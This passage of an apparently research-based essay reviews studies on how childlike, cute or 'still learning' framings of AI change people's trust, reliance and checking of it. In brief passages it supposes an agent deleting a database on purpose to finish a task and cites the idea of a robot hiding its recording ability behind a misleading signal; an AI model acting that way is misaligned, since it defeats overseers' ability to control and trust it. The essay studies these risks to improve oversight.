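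The "basic" description said that a student had built the AI, not that the AI was like a student, so it is not quite a childlike framing. The two descriptions also differed in the algorithm, the data and the developer's reputation, so it is impossible to tell which detail mattered. But the "basic" description set low expectations, and the students in the study followed the AI less.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, found the same for human and artificial advisers. Their participants estimated, for instance, how much purple there was in a mixed colour, or how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw an adviser's estimate and could change their own. This estimate was always the participant's own answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, regardless of who had supposedly given it. The researchers used the same method as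 weight of advice to measure how far people moved towards the adviser's estimate.

In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI with a grand name, such as "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System", and another worker from the same website. Both had supposedly scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment. Participants moved 57% of the way towards the AI's advice and 45% towards the worker's. Changing the descriptions in the second experiment reversed this preference. The human advisers were now a group of experts with years of experience, and the algorithm only combined the answers of several ordinary workers. Participants moved 58% of the way towards the experts' advice and 45% towards the algorithm's.

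Participants also rated each adviser's expertise, and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in influence in both experiments. Perceived competence is therefore the likely explanation, although participants gave the ratings after seeing the advice, and following it may have made the adviser seem more expert.

A third experiment compared three descriptions of a human with three of a machine:

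| Adviser | How far people moved towards the advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 69% |
| AI | 61% |
| Computer | 56% |
| Algorithm that combines workers' answers | 51% |
| Randomly chosen person | 44% |
| Another worker | 41% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the differences between the experts and the two ordinary humans remained significant. The three machines did not differ significantly from one another. A modest change in how a company describes its AI may therefore have less effect than the reversal in the first two experiments suggests, because that reversal came from changing the descriptions of both the human and the machine.

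Hou and Jung also excluded most of their participants, keeping 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They set the exclusion rules in advance because many people in a pilot study had moved the sliders at random. But one rule excluded anyone who moved sharply away from the advice, and some of those people may have been reacting against the adviser.

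Morabito and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people used a model's text. In the initials task, oversold participants submitted phrases that were about twice as close to the model's wording as those of undersold participants (0.32 against 0.17 on a similarity scale). Undersold participants wrote fewer but longer messages, and more of these were collaborative. Some of the difference may come from the models, because oversold participants had weaker ones on average.

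Participants who were told the model was weaker than it was got more involved, but their work was no better. The quality of the results depended on which model people actually used, and the description made no difference. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Hou and Jung planted errors, so their experiments can't show whether scepticism helped people catch them.

Making an AI more human-like does not necessarily make people follow it more. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) recruited 750 people to choose between job candidates with the help of an AI tool. They agreed with its recommendations less often when it had human-like features than when it seemed robotic. Positive or negative wording of the recommendations had no significant effect.

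### A dog, an avocado and a book

The pet comparison has been tested directly once, and had no significant effect on trust. In *Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), 341 people classified pictures of birds' beaks or looked up facts about birds, guided by a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no persona. The dog opened with "Woof woof, nice to meet you!" and said it was "super good at finding stuff".

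People found the dog more engaging than the book and enjoyed the task more with the dog. Their stated trust, the accuracy of their work and the time they took did not differ significantly between any of the personas. In the picture task, for example, average trust was 3.48 out of 5 with the dog and 3.52 with no persona.

Jung and colleagues chose metaphors that people see as both warm and competent, so the dog was not meant to lower anyone's expectations. The chatbot also gave participants questions but never suggested answers, so they had no advice from it to accept or check. The experiment suggests that a pet persona can make a system more likeable without making people trust it more, but it did not test whether people would check advice from a dog persona less carefully than advice from a professional one.

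### Do these findings conflict?

Separating the measures removes most of the apparent conflict. The table shows what happened when people expected an AI to be less capable.

| Study | What researchers measured | Effect of lower expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues, before use | Interest in trying the system | Lower |
| Khadpe and colleagues, after use | Usability and willingness to adopt | Higher |
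| Morabito and colleagues, after use | Ratings of usefulness and intelligence | Lower, but by less than before use |
| Morabito and colleagues, during use | Similarity to the model's wording (reliance) | Lower in one of three tasks |
| Chu and colleagues | Movement towards the AI's ratings (reliance) | Lower |
| Chu and colleagues | Stated trust | No significant difference |
| Hou and Jung, first two experiments | Movement towards the advice (reliance) | Lower |

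The studies' only real disagreement is about how people rate a system after using it. The studies that measured reliance had similar findings, and Khadpe and colleagues did not measure it. People can be delighted with a system described as a toddler and still hesitate to accept each thing it tells them.

Satisfaction with a system and reliance on its single answers affect different parts of oversight. People who are sceptical of each answer should catch more errors per task, but if they are pleased with the system, they may give it more tasks. More mistakes can then go undetected even though people check more carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets one task in ten wrong, and an office gives it 100 tasks a month and catches three of the ten errors. Seven get through. Now suppose the same AI is introduced as a toddler and does better than everyone expected, so the office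 gives it 200 tasks a month. Even if the staff check more carefully and catch half of the 20 errors, ten get through.

The scepticism may also fade with longer use. The students in Chu and colleagues' study saw the AI's ratings of only 12 answers, and Hou and Jung's participants answered only a few questions with each adviser. Someone who works with a "toddler" for months will increasingly judge it on its record. If that record is good, they may start to check it as little as they would a "professional", while still thinking of it as a harmless toddler.

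## Youthful looks and presumed harmlessness

People can judge a system's intentions by its looks when its record gives little evidence of them. They see adults with childlike faces as honest and kind, but also as naive and weak. Cute robots and avatars create some of the same impressions. Most of the robot studies measured affection or stated trust. A few came closer to measuring oversight by asking people to risk money or to judge how well a robot would protect their privacy, but none of them recorded whether people check a cute system less.

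### From baby schema to babyface

In 1943, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed the baby schema, a set of features that he thought trigger an urge to care for whatever has them, including dolls and animals. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates his original list: a large head, a domed forehead, large eyes set low in the head, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft and elastic skin, and chubby cheeks. He later added clumsy movement.

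Later researchers mostly studied only the face. In a standard experiment, Glocker and colleagues edited photographs of infants to give them wider faces, larger foreheads, bigger eyes, and smaller noses and mouths. People found these infants cuter and felt more inclined to look after them. But the features work as a whole, and Kawaguchi and Waller cite several studies in which eye size alone had little to do with cuteness. Enlarging only a robot's eyes may therefore not produce the same effect.

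Adults can have some of these features too. *Social Psychological Face Perception* (Zebrowitz and Montepare, 2008) reviews evidence that people attribute childlike traits to babyfaced adults, seeing them as naive, submissive, weak, warm and honest. In one experiment it describes, head profiles with less mature proportions seemed more lovable and less threatening, but also less reliable, intelligent and strong. Babyfaced people tend to miss out on leadership positions and mentally demanding tasks, but to do well when they apply for jobs that require a pleasant manner.

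Zebrowitz and Montepare explain this as a useful response to babies that people extend too widely. Ignoring a real baby would be a worse mistake than being too gentle with an adult who looks a bit like one, so people react to even a trace of babyish features. With a powerful AI agent that seems childlike, being too gentle may be a worse mistake than being too guarded.

The stereotype is also a poor guide to character. Some studies found that babyfaced college students were warmer and less aggressive than their peers. But in a more representative sample, babyfaced boys were more quarrelsome and hostile than other boys, and did better at school. Among young men at risk of delinquency, the babyfaced were more likely to offend, and babyfaced offenders committed more offences than other offenders. Zebrowitz and Montepare suggest that some boys behave this way to prove that they aren't childish.

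### Intent and ability in court

Courts provide the clearest evidence that a young-looking face makes people seem better intentioned but less capable. According to Zebrowitz and Montepare, babyfaced people are more likely than others to escape blame for intentional crimes, but less likely to escape it for negligence. Deseret News' *Courts are often kinder to baby faced people* (1998) reports Leslie Zebrowitz's explanation that people consider the babyfaced too naive and honest to do wrong on purpose. Carelessness, however, is consistent with that stereotype.

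One of these studies covered 506 real cases in small claims courts, with money at stake. The more babyfaced the defendants were, the more often they won if the claim concerned a deliberate act. They won less often if it concerned negligence, but this difference was not statistically significant. The defendants' age and attractiveness did not account for the pattern.

If people judge a childlike AI in the same way, they will expect it to make mistakes but not to do damage on purpose. That expectation could persist after something goes wrong. When an agent deletes a database, a team that thinks of it as a clumsy youngster may look for a bug and never ask whether the agent deleted the data to complete its task. The team needs to check both explanations, and the second calls for tighter permissions as well as a software fix.

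### A babyfaced chief executive

*Babyfaces, Trait Inferences, and Company Evaluations in a Public Relations Crisis* (Gorn, Jiang and Johar, 2008) tested whether people hold on to a first impression when the facts count against it, which the court studies can't show. Students in Hong Kong read an invented news story about a cough medicine that gave some users headaches. The company's chief executive denied having known about the problem. The researchers used software to make two versions of his photograph, one more babyish and one more mature.

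In the first experiment, with 134 students, the babyfaced executive seemed more honest when 1% of users had headaches (3.55 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale). The students also thought better of his company. When 20% of users had headaches, his face made no significant difference, presumably because it was hard to believe that nobody at the company had noticed the problem.

The second experiment, with 194 students, tested whether this correction takes mental effort. While reading, half the students had to remember a seven-digit number and the other half a single digit. The table shows their average opinion of the company, from 1 (bad) to 7 (good).

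| What students had to remember | Users with headaches | Babyfaced executive | Mature-faced executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 1% | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| One digit | 20% | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| Seven digits | 1% | 3.64 | 3.18 |
| Seven digits | 20% | 3.76 | 2.96 |

Students again discounted the babyface when the harm was widespread if they had only one digit to remember, but not if they had seven. Of those remembering seven digits, 85% could still say what share of users had headaches, but they apparently had no attention to spare for what it implied. The same pattern was weaker and not statistically significant in ratings of the executive's honesty, so the finding is firmer for opinions of the company.

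This result is worrying for oversight, although the experiment measured opinions of a person and a company, not how people check a machine. People often supervise software alongside other work, and a tired reviewer could remember every detail of an incident report about a cute assistant and still think of the assistant as innocent.

This impression can change, however. In a third experiment, 111 students first spent five minutes memorising photographs of six supposed offenders. For some students, the babyfaced men had committed the most deliberate offences, such as driving at 150 kilometres an hour in a 30 zone. These students then had a lower opinion of the company with the babyfaced executive (2.72 against 3.28). Three counterexamples reversed the usual preference, at least for a few minutes. A firm could try something similar by showing staff a few incidents in which friendly-looking systems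 did serious damage.

The last experiment shows that looking innocent can also count against someone. Another 98 students read that the company had appointed a new chief executive. If his predecessor had deceived customers, they rated a babyfaced man the better choice (4.87 against 4.21 on an eight-point scale). If his predecessor had been too naive, they preferred a mature-faced man (4.40 against 3.83). They also thought the mature-faced man was more likely to check his scientists' reports carefully and stay on his guard.

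### Would a cute AI hurt anyone?

*Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) comes closest to measuring presumed harmlessness in an AI. Zhang and Liu used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In their third experiment, they showed 346 Chinese university students either a cute or a less cute avatar of an AI that controlled the switch and asked how likely the AI was to divert the trolley.

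Students who saw the cute avatar put the chance at 63% on average, and those who saw the other avatar put it at 72%. These figures adjust for what the students said they would do themselves, which influenced their predictions. The researchers found similar gaps in the first two experiments, which involved human decision-makers. The figures were 55% for a babyfaced person and 68% for a mature-faced one, and 60% for the childlike Chinese name Guoguo, which repeats a syllable, and 69% for Guo.

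It is less clear why the cute AI seemed less likely to sacrifice someone. Warmth can't explain the gap. Students did rate the cute AI as warmer (4.56 against 3.70 out of 7), but those who saw an avatar as warmer tended to expect it to divert the trolley *more* often. They may have thought that a cute AI wouldn't hurt anyone, or just that it wouldn't do anything, since diverting the trolley takes action. Zhang and Liu could not separate these beliefs, and they did not check whether students believed that the AI was making its own decisions or imagined a person behind the avatar.

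Either belief would be a bad basis for supervising an AI agent that has the authority to act. An overseer who thinks the agent is passive, for instance, will see little need to restrict what it can do without being asked.

People did not see the cute avatar as significantly less competent than the other one, and the babyface had no effect on perceived expertise in the first executive experiment. But the word "toddler" made people expect little of Khadpe and colleagues' chatbot, and low expectations are at least a reason to look for mistakes. A cute picture could make a system seem harmless without giving people that reason.

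### Affection for robots

*The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what people feel towards cute machines. The study covered all 251 robots in a research database of human-like robots, and each participant saw pictures of about 50 of them. One group of 156 people rated the robots' cuteness and the emotions they evoked. A separate group of 152 rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it.

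The cuter a robot seemed, the more people wanted to look after it (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). Different people rated cuteness and care, so the link can't come from some participants rating everything highly. Robots that looked younger also seemed cuter, as the baby schema predicts.

The researchers then estimated how much of the link runs through emotion. In their model, a one-point increase in cuteness goes with an increase of 0.62 in the desire to care:

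0.62 = 0.21 (direct) + 0.27 (through more positive emotions) + 0.14 (through fewer negative emotions).

Emotion therefore accounts for about two thirds of the link between cuteness and the wish to care. This estimate comes from ratings collected at one time, so it does not prove that cuteness causes the emotions, which in turn cause the wish to care. Cuteness and positive emotion were also so closely correlated (0.94) that participants may hardly have told them apart.

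How human a robot looked was not significantly related to how cute participants found it. Research on human-like AI in general, which is far more plentiful, therefore can't replace research on childlike AI. Participants often disagreed about which robots were cute, even though the average ratings were reliable. Some members of a team may not be charmed by a face that most of their colleagues find cute, and they might be better suited to take charge of checking.

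Perugia and colleagues measured emotions and intentions, not trust or oversight, and their participants saw only still pictures. They do describe an experiment on behaviour by Feng and colleagues, who filmed people with soft toy robots for a minute each. A babyish shape and voice led people to show more caring behaviour, such as comforting the robot. Wanting to protect a robot is not the same as trusting it, but it can conflict with supervising it, because an overseer has to protect other people from the system, which may mean restricting it or switching it off.

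### Do babyish robots seem more trustworthy?

The evidence on trust is more mixed. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (Barrow and Moore, 2025), 32 people sat opposite Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot showed eight faces, which combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eye shapes, and thin or thick eyebrows. Participants rated each face on five statements, including "The robot is deceptive" and "The robot is reliable".

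Participants also played an investment game with each face. The player receives tokens and decides how many to give a partner. Those tokens are multiplied, and the partner decides how many to give back, so giving more means risking more on the partner's goodwill. The researchers did not tell participants what the robot returned, to keep the rounds independent.

Faces with round eyes had an average trust score of 4.31 out of 7, compared with 3.75 for narrow eyes. Eye shape also significantly affected how many tokens people gave. Eye size had no significant overall effect on trust scores (4.05 for large eyes and 4.01 for small ones) or on the number of tokens given. The most trusted face had small, round eyes and thin eyebrows.

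The result for large eyes is weak evidence against the baby schema, because the software stretched the eyes without adjusting the rest of the face, and some participants called them "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The game is more informative than the questionnaire because people had to hand something over, as they do when they delegate. But the only real money at stake was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers, and forming a first impression of a silent face is very different from working with an AI system for months.

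*When Trustworthiness Meets Face* also found, in an experiment with 211 people, that robots with round eyes seemed more trustworthy than robots with narrow ones. A smiling or neutral mouth helped too. Perugia and colleagues cite two studies of babyish faces as a whole. Song and colleagues found that babyish features made a robot seem more trustworthy. Chen and Jia (2023) edited the faces of five robots and found the same, although babyish features may become off-putting if exaggerated on very lifelike robots.

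In *Cross-cultural Design and Evaluation of Robot Prototypes based on Kawaii (Cute) Attributes*, Berque, Chiba and colleagues (2021) compared designs for virtual robots in a study with college students from the United States and Japan. The students preferred to be around the cuter robots and found those with babyish features less intimidating and more approachable, but not more trustworthy.

The studies used different robots and changed different features, which may be enough to explain why they disagree. Another possible reason is that "trustworthy" can mean honest or reliable, and a babyish face might raise one impression and lower the other. Barrow and Moore's results do not support this, because their participants' answers about deception, integrity and reliability rose and fell together.

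A well-designed babyish face probably increases stated trust a little at first sight. Berque and colleagues' result may be more revealing for oversight, though, because it suggests that people can become less wary of a robot without trusting it more. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this change. Someone who feels no threat from a machine may see no reason to limit its access, even if they would not call it trustworthy.

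### Telling people what a chatbot wants

A company can also make an AI seem well-intentioned just by describing it that way, without giving it a face. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this with a mental health chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model. According to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, they told some participants that the chatbot was caring, some that it was manipulative, and some that it had no motives, before all of them used the same chatbot.

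Most participants who were told that the AI was caring said afterwards that it was. They also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the other participants did. But only 24% of those who were told that it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service said it seemed malicious.

People may find it easier to believe that a machine has good intentions than bad ones. Pataranutaporn suggests that the result may reflect a general bias towards the positive, or that people wanted to judge the chatbot for themselves. The participants who rejected the warning may also simply have been right, if the chatbot never tried to sell anything. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed real manipulation.

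The descriptions also changed the conversations, which became increasingly positive for people who expected a caring chatbot and more negative for those who expected manipulation. Language models tend to match a user's tone, so a user who expects kindness may get friendlier replies and take them as proof that the chatbot is kind. This makes beliefs about a chatbot's intentions harder to correct than beliefs about its competence, because asking politely doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

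The experiment examined stated motives, not a childlike framing, and measured perceptions after a single session. It is still relevant because calling an AI a child implies good intentions without stating them. A company that gives its chatbot a round face and a small voice can suggest that the chatbot is caring without advertising it as "caring", a claim that critics could challenge.

### From affection to privacy

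People give a home robot access when they let it see and hear them, so what they allow is a better guide to oversight than how they feel about it. In *A Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots*, Lindblom, Van Otterdijk and Torresen (2024) showed videos of three different robots to 50 people with little or no experience of robots. PLEO looks like a baby dinosaur, Pepper has a childlike human shape, and TIAGo is mechanical-looking with an asymmetrical body.

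Participants thought PLEO would protect their privacy best. They saw Pepper as more invasive than PLEO but less invasive than TIAGo, which they found hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that a cute appearance may lead people to trust a robot more and so be willing to share their data.

The order fits the idea that cuteness makes people less wary, but the study can't establish it. The three robots also differ in size, movement and apparent purpose. People may have reasoned, sensibly, that a toy dinosaur has less use for their data than a robot built to work around the house. They were also judging videos, so they didn't have to decide whether to leave a robot switched on in the bedroom.

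People may also tell a cute system more. Zhang and Liu mention that cute avatars in a university's whistleblowing system made students less afraid of retaliation and more willing to report wrongdoing. That effect may be welcome, but the avatar doesn't protect students from retaliation. Their risk depends on who reads the reports and how the university treats the people who make them.

In 2019, Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that cuteness in home robots can be a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. Perugia and colleagues summarise three parts of the argument. A cute robot may tempt people to start using it on impulse, before thinking about the terms of service. Its baby-like features may conceal how it collects data, since big eyes often contain cameras. And its apparent vulnerability may give users a false sense of control.

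In an article in The Conversation, researchers on cute design looked at several home robots, including Jibo and Kuri, and noticed that the makers had deliberately limited each one. Some had no limbs, some couldn't speak and some couldn't move. The researchers argue that such visible weakness puts the robot in a position of less power, which reassures people who might otherwise hesitate to let a robot into their homes. Yet these robots recognise the family's faces and voices, connect to the internet and hold a great deal of personal data, which makes them attractive to hackers.

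A robot without arms can't hit anyone or steal valuables, so people are right to see it as physically harmless, but its apparent weakness has no bearing on what it can record and send. Appearance is even less informative for an AI agent on a computer, because a cartoon puppy on the screen doesn't show which files the agent can open or which payments it can make.

Whether the design is manipulative depends partly on what the maker is hiding. The philosopher John Danaher describes a form of deception in which a robot gives a misleading signal to conceal an ability, for example by looking away while it keeps recording through hidden cameras. Citing this idea, Perugia and colleagues suggest that cuteness could work in the same way if a company used it with an ulterior motive. They are most concerned about children and people with dementia, who are more inclined to see machines as human-like and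 less aware of what a robot can do.

Lacey and Caudwell make a plausible argument about design, but they don't measure its effects. Researchers could test the argument by giving the same robot a cute or a plain shell and recording how many people read the terms, cover the camera or refuse a request for data. Until someone does this, the evidence that affection makes people less cautious consists mainly of opinions about pictures and videos.

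### Interest, usefulness and care

Cuteness may not matter much, partly because people soon want a machine to do something. Maeiro and colleagues (2025), cited by Perugia and colleagues, found that cuteness increased initial interest in service robots in the travel industry but did not lead to acceptance. Expected usefulness and performance influenced both interest and acceptance. Guo and colleagues (2024) found that cuteness made people more willing to interact with robots that offered entertainment or friendly conversation, but had no effect for services such as financial advice or car repairs. The robots Jibo and Kuri were cute but failed commercially.

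These studies measured willingness to use a robot, and they suggest that a cute face won't persuade an office to adopt a useless AI or keep using it. They are less reassuring about a useful AI, because its looks can still influence how dangerous people think it is. People also tend to make the decisions that matter most for access, such as accepting the terms and granting permissions, when they first set a system up, which is when its charm is strongest and they have the least experience of what it does.

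A more surprising objection is that cuteness may make people *more* careful. Nittono and colleagues (2012) showed people pictures of baby or adult animals before giving them tasks that required focused attention. Those who had seen the baby animals worked more carefully and did better. This is one of the few findings about cuteness based on how people work rather than what they say, and it suggests that cuteness can make people more attentive instead of lowering their guard.

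Nittono and colleagues found that people did tasks more carefully after seeing pictures of baby animals, but this doesn't show that people would check a cute AI more carefully. The pictures were unrelated to the tasks, and nobody had to decide whether to be suspicious of the animals. Baby animals probably prompt gentleness, which helps people handle fragile things but not investigate what something has done. The pictures also narrowed people's attention, so a cute mascot beside a draft might help someone spot a wrong figure in it but miss an alert in another window that the agent has just opened the payroll.

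## Expected learning and the forgiveness of mistakes

A user may forgive an AI's mistake out of affection, or because they expect it to do better next time. Framing the AI as a student gives users a reason to expect improvement, since students make mistakes as they learn. In experiments, people relied more on software that they had watched improve or that was labeled as "learning". But following a system's advice more often doesn't necessarily mean checking it less, and many deployed AI systems don't learn from a user's corrections.

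### Why a machine's mistakes count for more

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) imagine a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives at work 20 minutes late. Most people would forgive the mistake if it was their own, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made it. The researchers coined the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing human judgement over an algorithm that performs better.

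Their participants thought algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, but much worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a good reason to abandon software after an error, because they expect it to make the same error again. Calling the software a student removes that reason by implying that it will learn.

People who forgive an AI's mistakes because they expect it to learn may keep using it, or they may correct it less. An accountant whose AI misfiles a receipt could keep using it without weakening oversight if she checks every receipt from then on. Oversight weakens if she points out the mistake once and then stops checking because she assumes the AI has learned.

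Many chatbot users say they trust its answers but also check them. In the survey *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% said they always verify factual content and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot's answers if it had all the necessary data, but "always" checked them. These habits are self-reported, and people may check less carefully than they say.

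### Describing an AI as able to learn

Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) tested the wording most directly in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*. They ran a randomized online experiment with 592 people about dynamic electricity tariffs, whose prices change over time. They described the AI's ability to learn in either positive or negative terms, and did the same for its autonomy, while keeping the factual information the same.

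A positive description of learning increased trust and was linked to reliance only through trust (full mediation). A positive description of autonomy reduced reliance, and trust did not fully explain this. People may have wanted to make the decision themselves, whatever they thought of the system.

A student is still learning and isn't yet independent. The experiment suggests that describing an AI in both of these ways could make people rely on it more. Saying it is still learning could raise their trust, and saying it isn't yet independent could avoid the reluctance that talk of autonomy produced. This is an inference, because Strunk and colleagues did not call the AI a student. They also tested how people respond to a description of an AI, not to a mistake.

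### Watching software improve

Earlier experiments tested how people respond after seeing software make errors. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and to estimate the number of calls on a given day. Participants had six pieces of information, such as the day of the week and whether a promotion was running. They made eight practice estimates and then a ninth that determined their bonus.

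In the ninth round, everyone made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". Some participants had not seen the adviser's earlier estimates. The others had seen them alongside the correct answers in all eight practice rounds, and the adviser's errors either shrank steadily over those rounds or did not.

The table shows how far, on average, people moved towards the adviser's estimate.

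| What participants had seen before | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| None of the adviser's estimates | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight estimates without steady improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight estimates with steady improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Reliance on the software fell from 74.6% to 39.9% when people saw it make errors without improving. When it did improve, reliance was 63.6%, significantly higher than for the software that didn't. Reliance on the human expert did not fall after the same errors, although the gap between the expert and the software that did not improve was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1).

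Participants relied more on the improving software even though its average error was higher, at 6.3% compared with 5.5% for the other version. Its error fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth, when the other version's error was also 4.5%. Participants therefore gave the early mistakes less weight than a simple average would.

This was probably sensible. If the errors of the person and the software are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

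*w* = *h*² / (*h*² + *s*²),

where *h* is the person's typical error and *s* the software's. People in an earlier test averaged an error of 5.5%. With 4.5% for the improving software, the best weight is about 60%, close to what participants gave it. For software with an error of 5.5%, it is 50%, and participants gave that version less. The calculation is rough, since the person and the software used the same information and probably made some of the same errors. But it suggests that watching the software improve brought people's reliance closer to the right level.

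However, the researchers did not call the software a learner. Participants saw the correct answers and could judge its progress for themselves, whereas people who are only told that software is a "student" have to assume it is improving. Berger and colleagues note that real machine learning can include temporary setbacks, so the smooth improvement in their study was a best case. They also say they don't know how bad the early performance could be before people gave up on the software.

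Two other sets of experiments support this. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies that traced part of the aversion to the belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting that an algorithm could learn made people more willing to use it. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 905 people, the preference for humans over AI shrank when both had improved over time. This held for tattoo design as well as for law, logistics and sales. The 2025 study measured which performer people prefer, so it bears on whether they would adopt an AI, not on how they would supervise it.

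### "Still learning" as a label and as an apology

Khadpe and colleagues, who ran the toddler experiment, suggested introducing a bot as a "professional trainee" but did not test the phrase. Chacón, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, tested a similar idea by adding an explicit "learning" label to algorithms. In five studies with 1,167 participants and money at stake, people could choose an algorithm or take its advice on financial or healthcare tasks. They used the labeled algorithms more than the unlabeled ones.

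Accuracy still affected how much people used the labelled algorithms. Once it passed a threshold, further gains increased the use of labelled algorithms more than that of unlabelled ones. People may have taken good results from a "learning" algorithm as a sign that it would keep improving. The label could have a quite different effect on people who have just seen the algorithm make a serious error.

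A promise to improve seems to work less well after an error. In *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of two experiments, people received accurate estimates from an AI or a human expert, then one large error. The adviser then gave no apology, a simple apology, or an apology with an explanation. One explanation was that the tool did "not yet support" certain features of the image, which implied that it would improve. Another was that the information the AI had received was at fault.

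A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In a weight-estimation task, which has a correct answer, the AI restored more reliance by blaming the information than by admitting a limitation that might later disappear. According to the summary, this is because users assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, the word "yet" isn't enough to make them think of the AI as a student, and they mainly learn from the admission that it lacks a skill.

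People also lose patience with repeated mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which, after a robot had made three mistakes, neither apologies, denials, explanations nor promises to do better fully restored trust. The article adds that robots therefore don't get the chance to learn from their mistakes. This repeats the student framing by assuming that the robot would learn if people were more patient.

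An AI can admit a mistake without promising anything. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chatbot. They trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes than if it did nothing to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. This kind of message also helps oversight because people can see from it which part needs fixing, which they can't see from "I'm still learning."

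### Forgiveness out of affection

Cuteness can make people more forgiving of mistakes even if they don't expect improvement. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports seven laboratory experiments on AI assistants for tourism and hospitality. The experiments varied whether the assistant had a cute appearance, voice or way of speaking, and customers tolerated its failures more if it was cute.

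People's feelings of tenderness and their expectations of the assistant's performance accounted for the effect. It also depended on how severe the failure was and whether the customer was under time pressure. A guest who is patient with a cute assistant that recommends a closed restaurant may not be patient with one that makes them miss a flight.

People may forgive an AI's mistakes because they expect it to learn or because they find it sweet. Expected learning is a prediction about the assistant's next attempt, so people who rely on it have good reason to become stricter when the assistant repeats the same error. Tenderness is about the assistant itself, so a repeated error doesn't give people that reason. An assistant that is both cute and "still learning" could therefore keep people's goodwill even after they notice that it isn't improving.

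Lv and colleagues measured customers' tolerance, which is closer to satisfaction than to oversight. Forgiving a bad restaurant recommendation does little harm, but a manager who forgives a wrong payment as readily may leave the AI with the authority to make another.

### Does a forgiven mistake lead to less checking?

People can keep following a system they know is unreliable, even if nobody has told them it is learning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from assistants that varied in helpfulness, and found out over several trials how good the advice had been. They rated the worst assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one, and had a fairly accurate idea of how often the worst one was wrong. On the final trial, the worst assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time, significantly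 more than chance.

A fluent argument may persuade people even when its source has a bad record. A study of the student framing would therefore need a comparison group that sees the same errors without the framing. Otherwise the researchers could conclude that people had forgiven the errors when the argument had simply persuaded them.

Such a study would also need to count how many later errors people catch, because expecting an AI to learn could make people check its work more or less. People who think of an AI as a student may correct it more, since marking work is part of a teacher's job and they believe each correction will help it improve. They may also check less over time, because they think their corrections are working.

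An invented example shows what this could cost. An AI does 100 tasks a month and gets ten wrong. Its reviewer starts by checking everything, and her checks catch every error. She believes that her corrections reduce the error rate by a tenth each month, so she reduces her checking at the same pace. After twelve months, she thinks that the error rate is

10% × 0.9¹² ≈ 2.8%,

and she checks 28 of the 100 tasks. She expects to miss about two errors a month in the other 72. If the AI hasn't learned anything, she misses about seven.

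She would also have trouble noticing this. She catches fewer errors each month because she checks fewer tasks, and the falling count looks like progress. She can avoid this mistake by checking a random sample of tasks and tracking the share that contain errors.

### Does correcting a model teach it?

Ordinary use does not change a language model's parameters, which store its learned abilities. When a user corrects the model, the correction becomes part of the text that the model processes before its next reply. The correction can improve the rest of the conversation, which makes the model look like a student who has understood. It is not carried into a new conversation unless the product has saved it.

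What the product does with a correction therefore determines how much improvement the user can expect.

| What happens to the correction | Where it can help |
|---|---|
| It stays in the conversation | Later answers in the same conversation |
| The product saves it in memory | Later conversations that draw on that memory |
| The developer uses it to retrain the model | A later version, possibly for all users |

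UX Magazine's *Why Gemini's Reassurances Fail Users* quotes Gemini 1.5, an old version of Google's model, as saying "I am still under development and learning" and calling the user's feedback invaluable. According to the article, however, language models can't use negative feedback from a single interaction to prevent the error from happening again. The statement may still have been true of Gemini as a product, since developers keep training new versions, but a user could easily take it to mean that the chatbot had learned from their correction.

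Memory makes the student comparison more accurate. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that AI agents with persistent memory change their behaviour over time in response to the user. If an agent saves the instruction "send invoices over $5,000 to Dana", it may handle the next large invoice correctly. But the saved note helps only if the agent retrieves it, applies it to the right cases and follows it. A student who understands why Dana sees large invoices might also ask her about an unusual small one, a connection the agent may not make. If the instruction was wrong, memory can also preserve the mistake.

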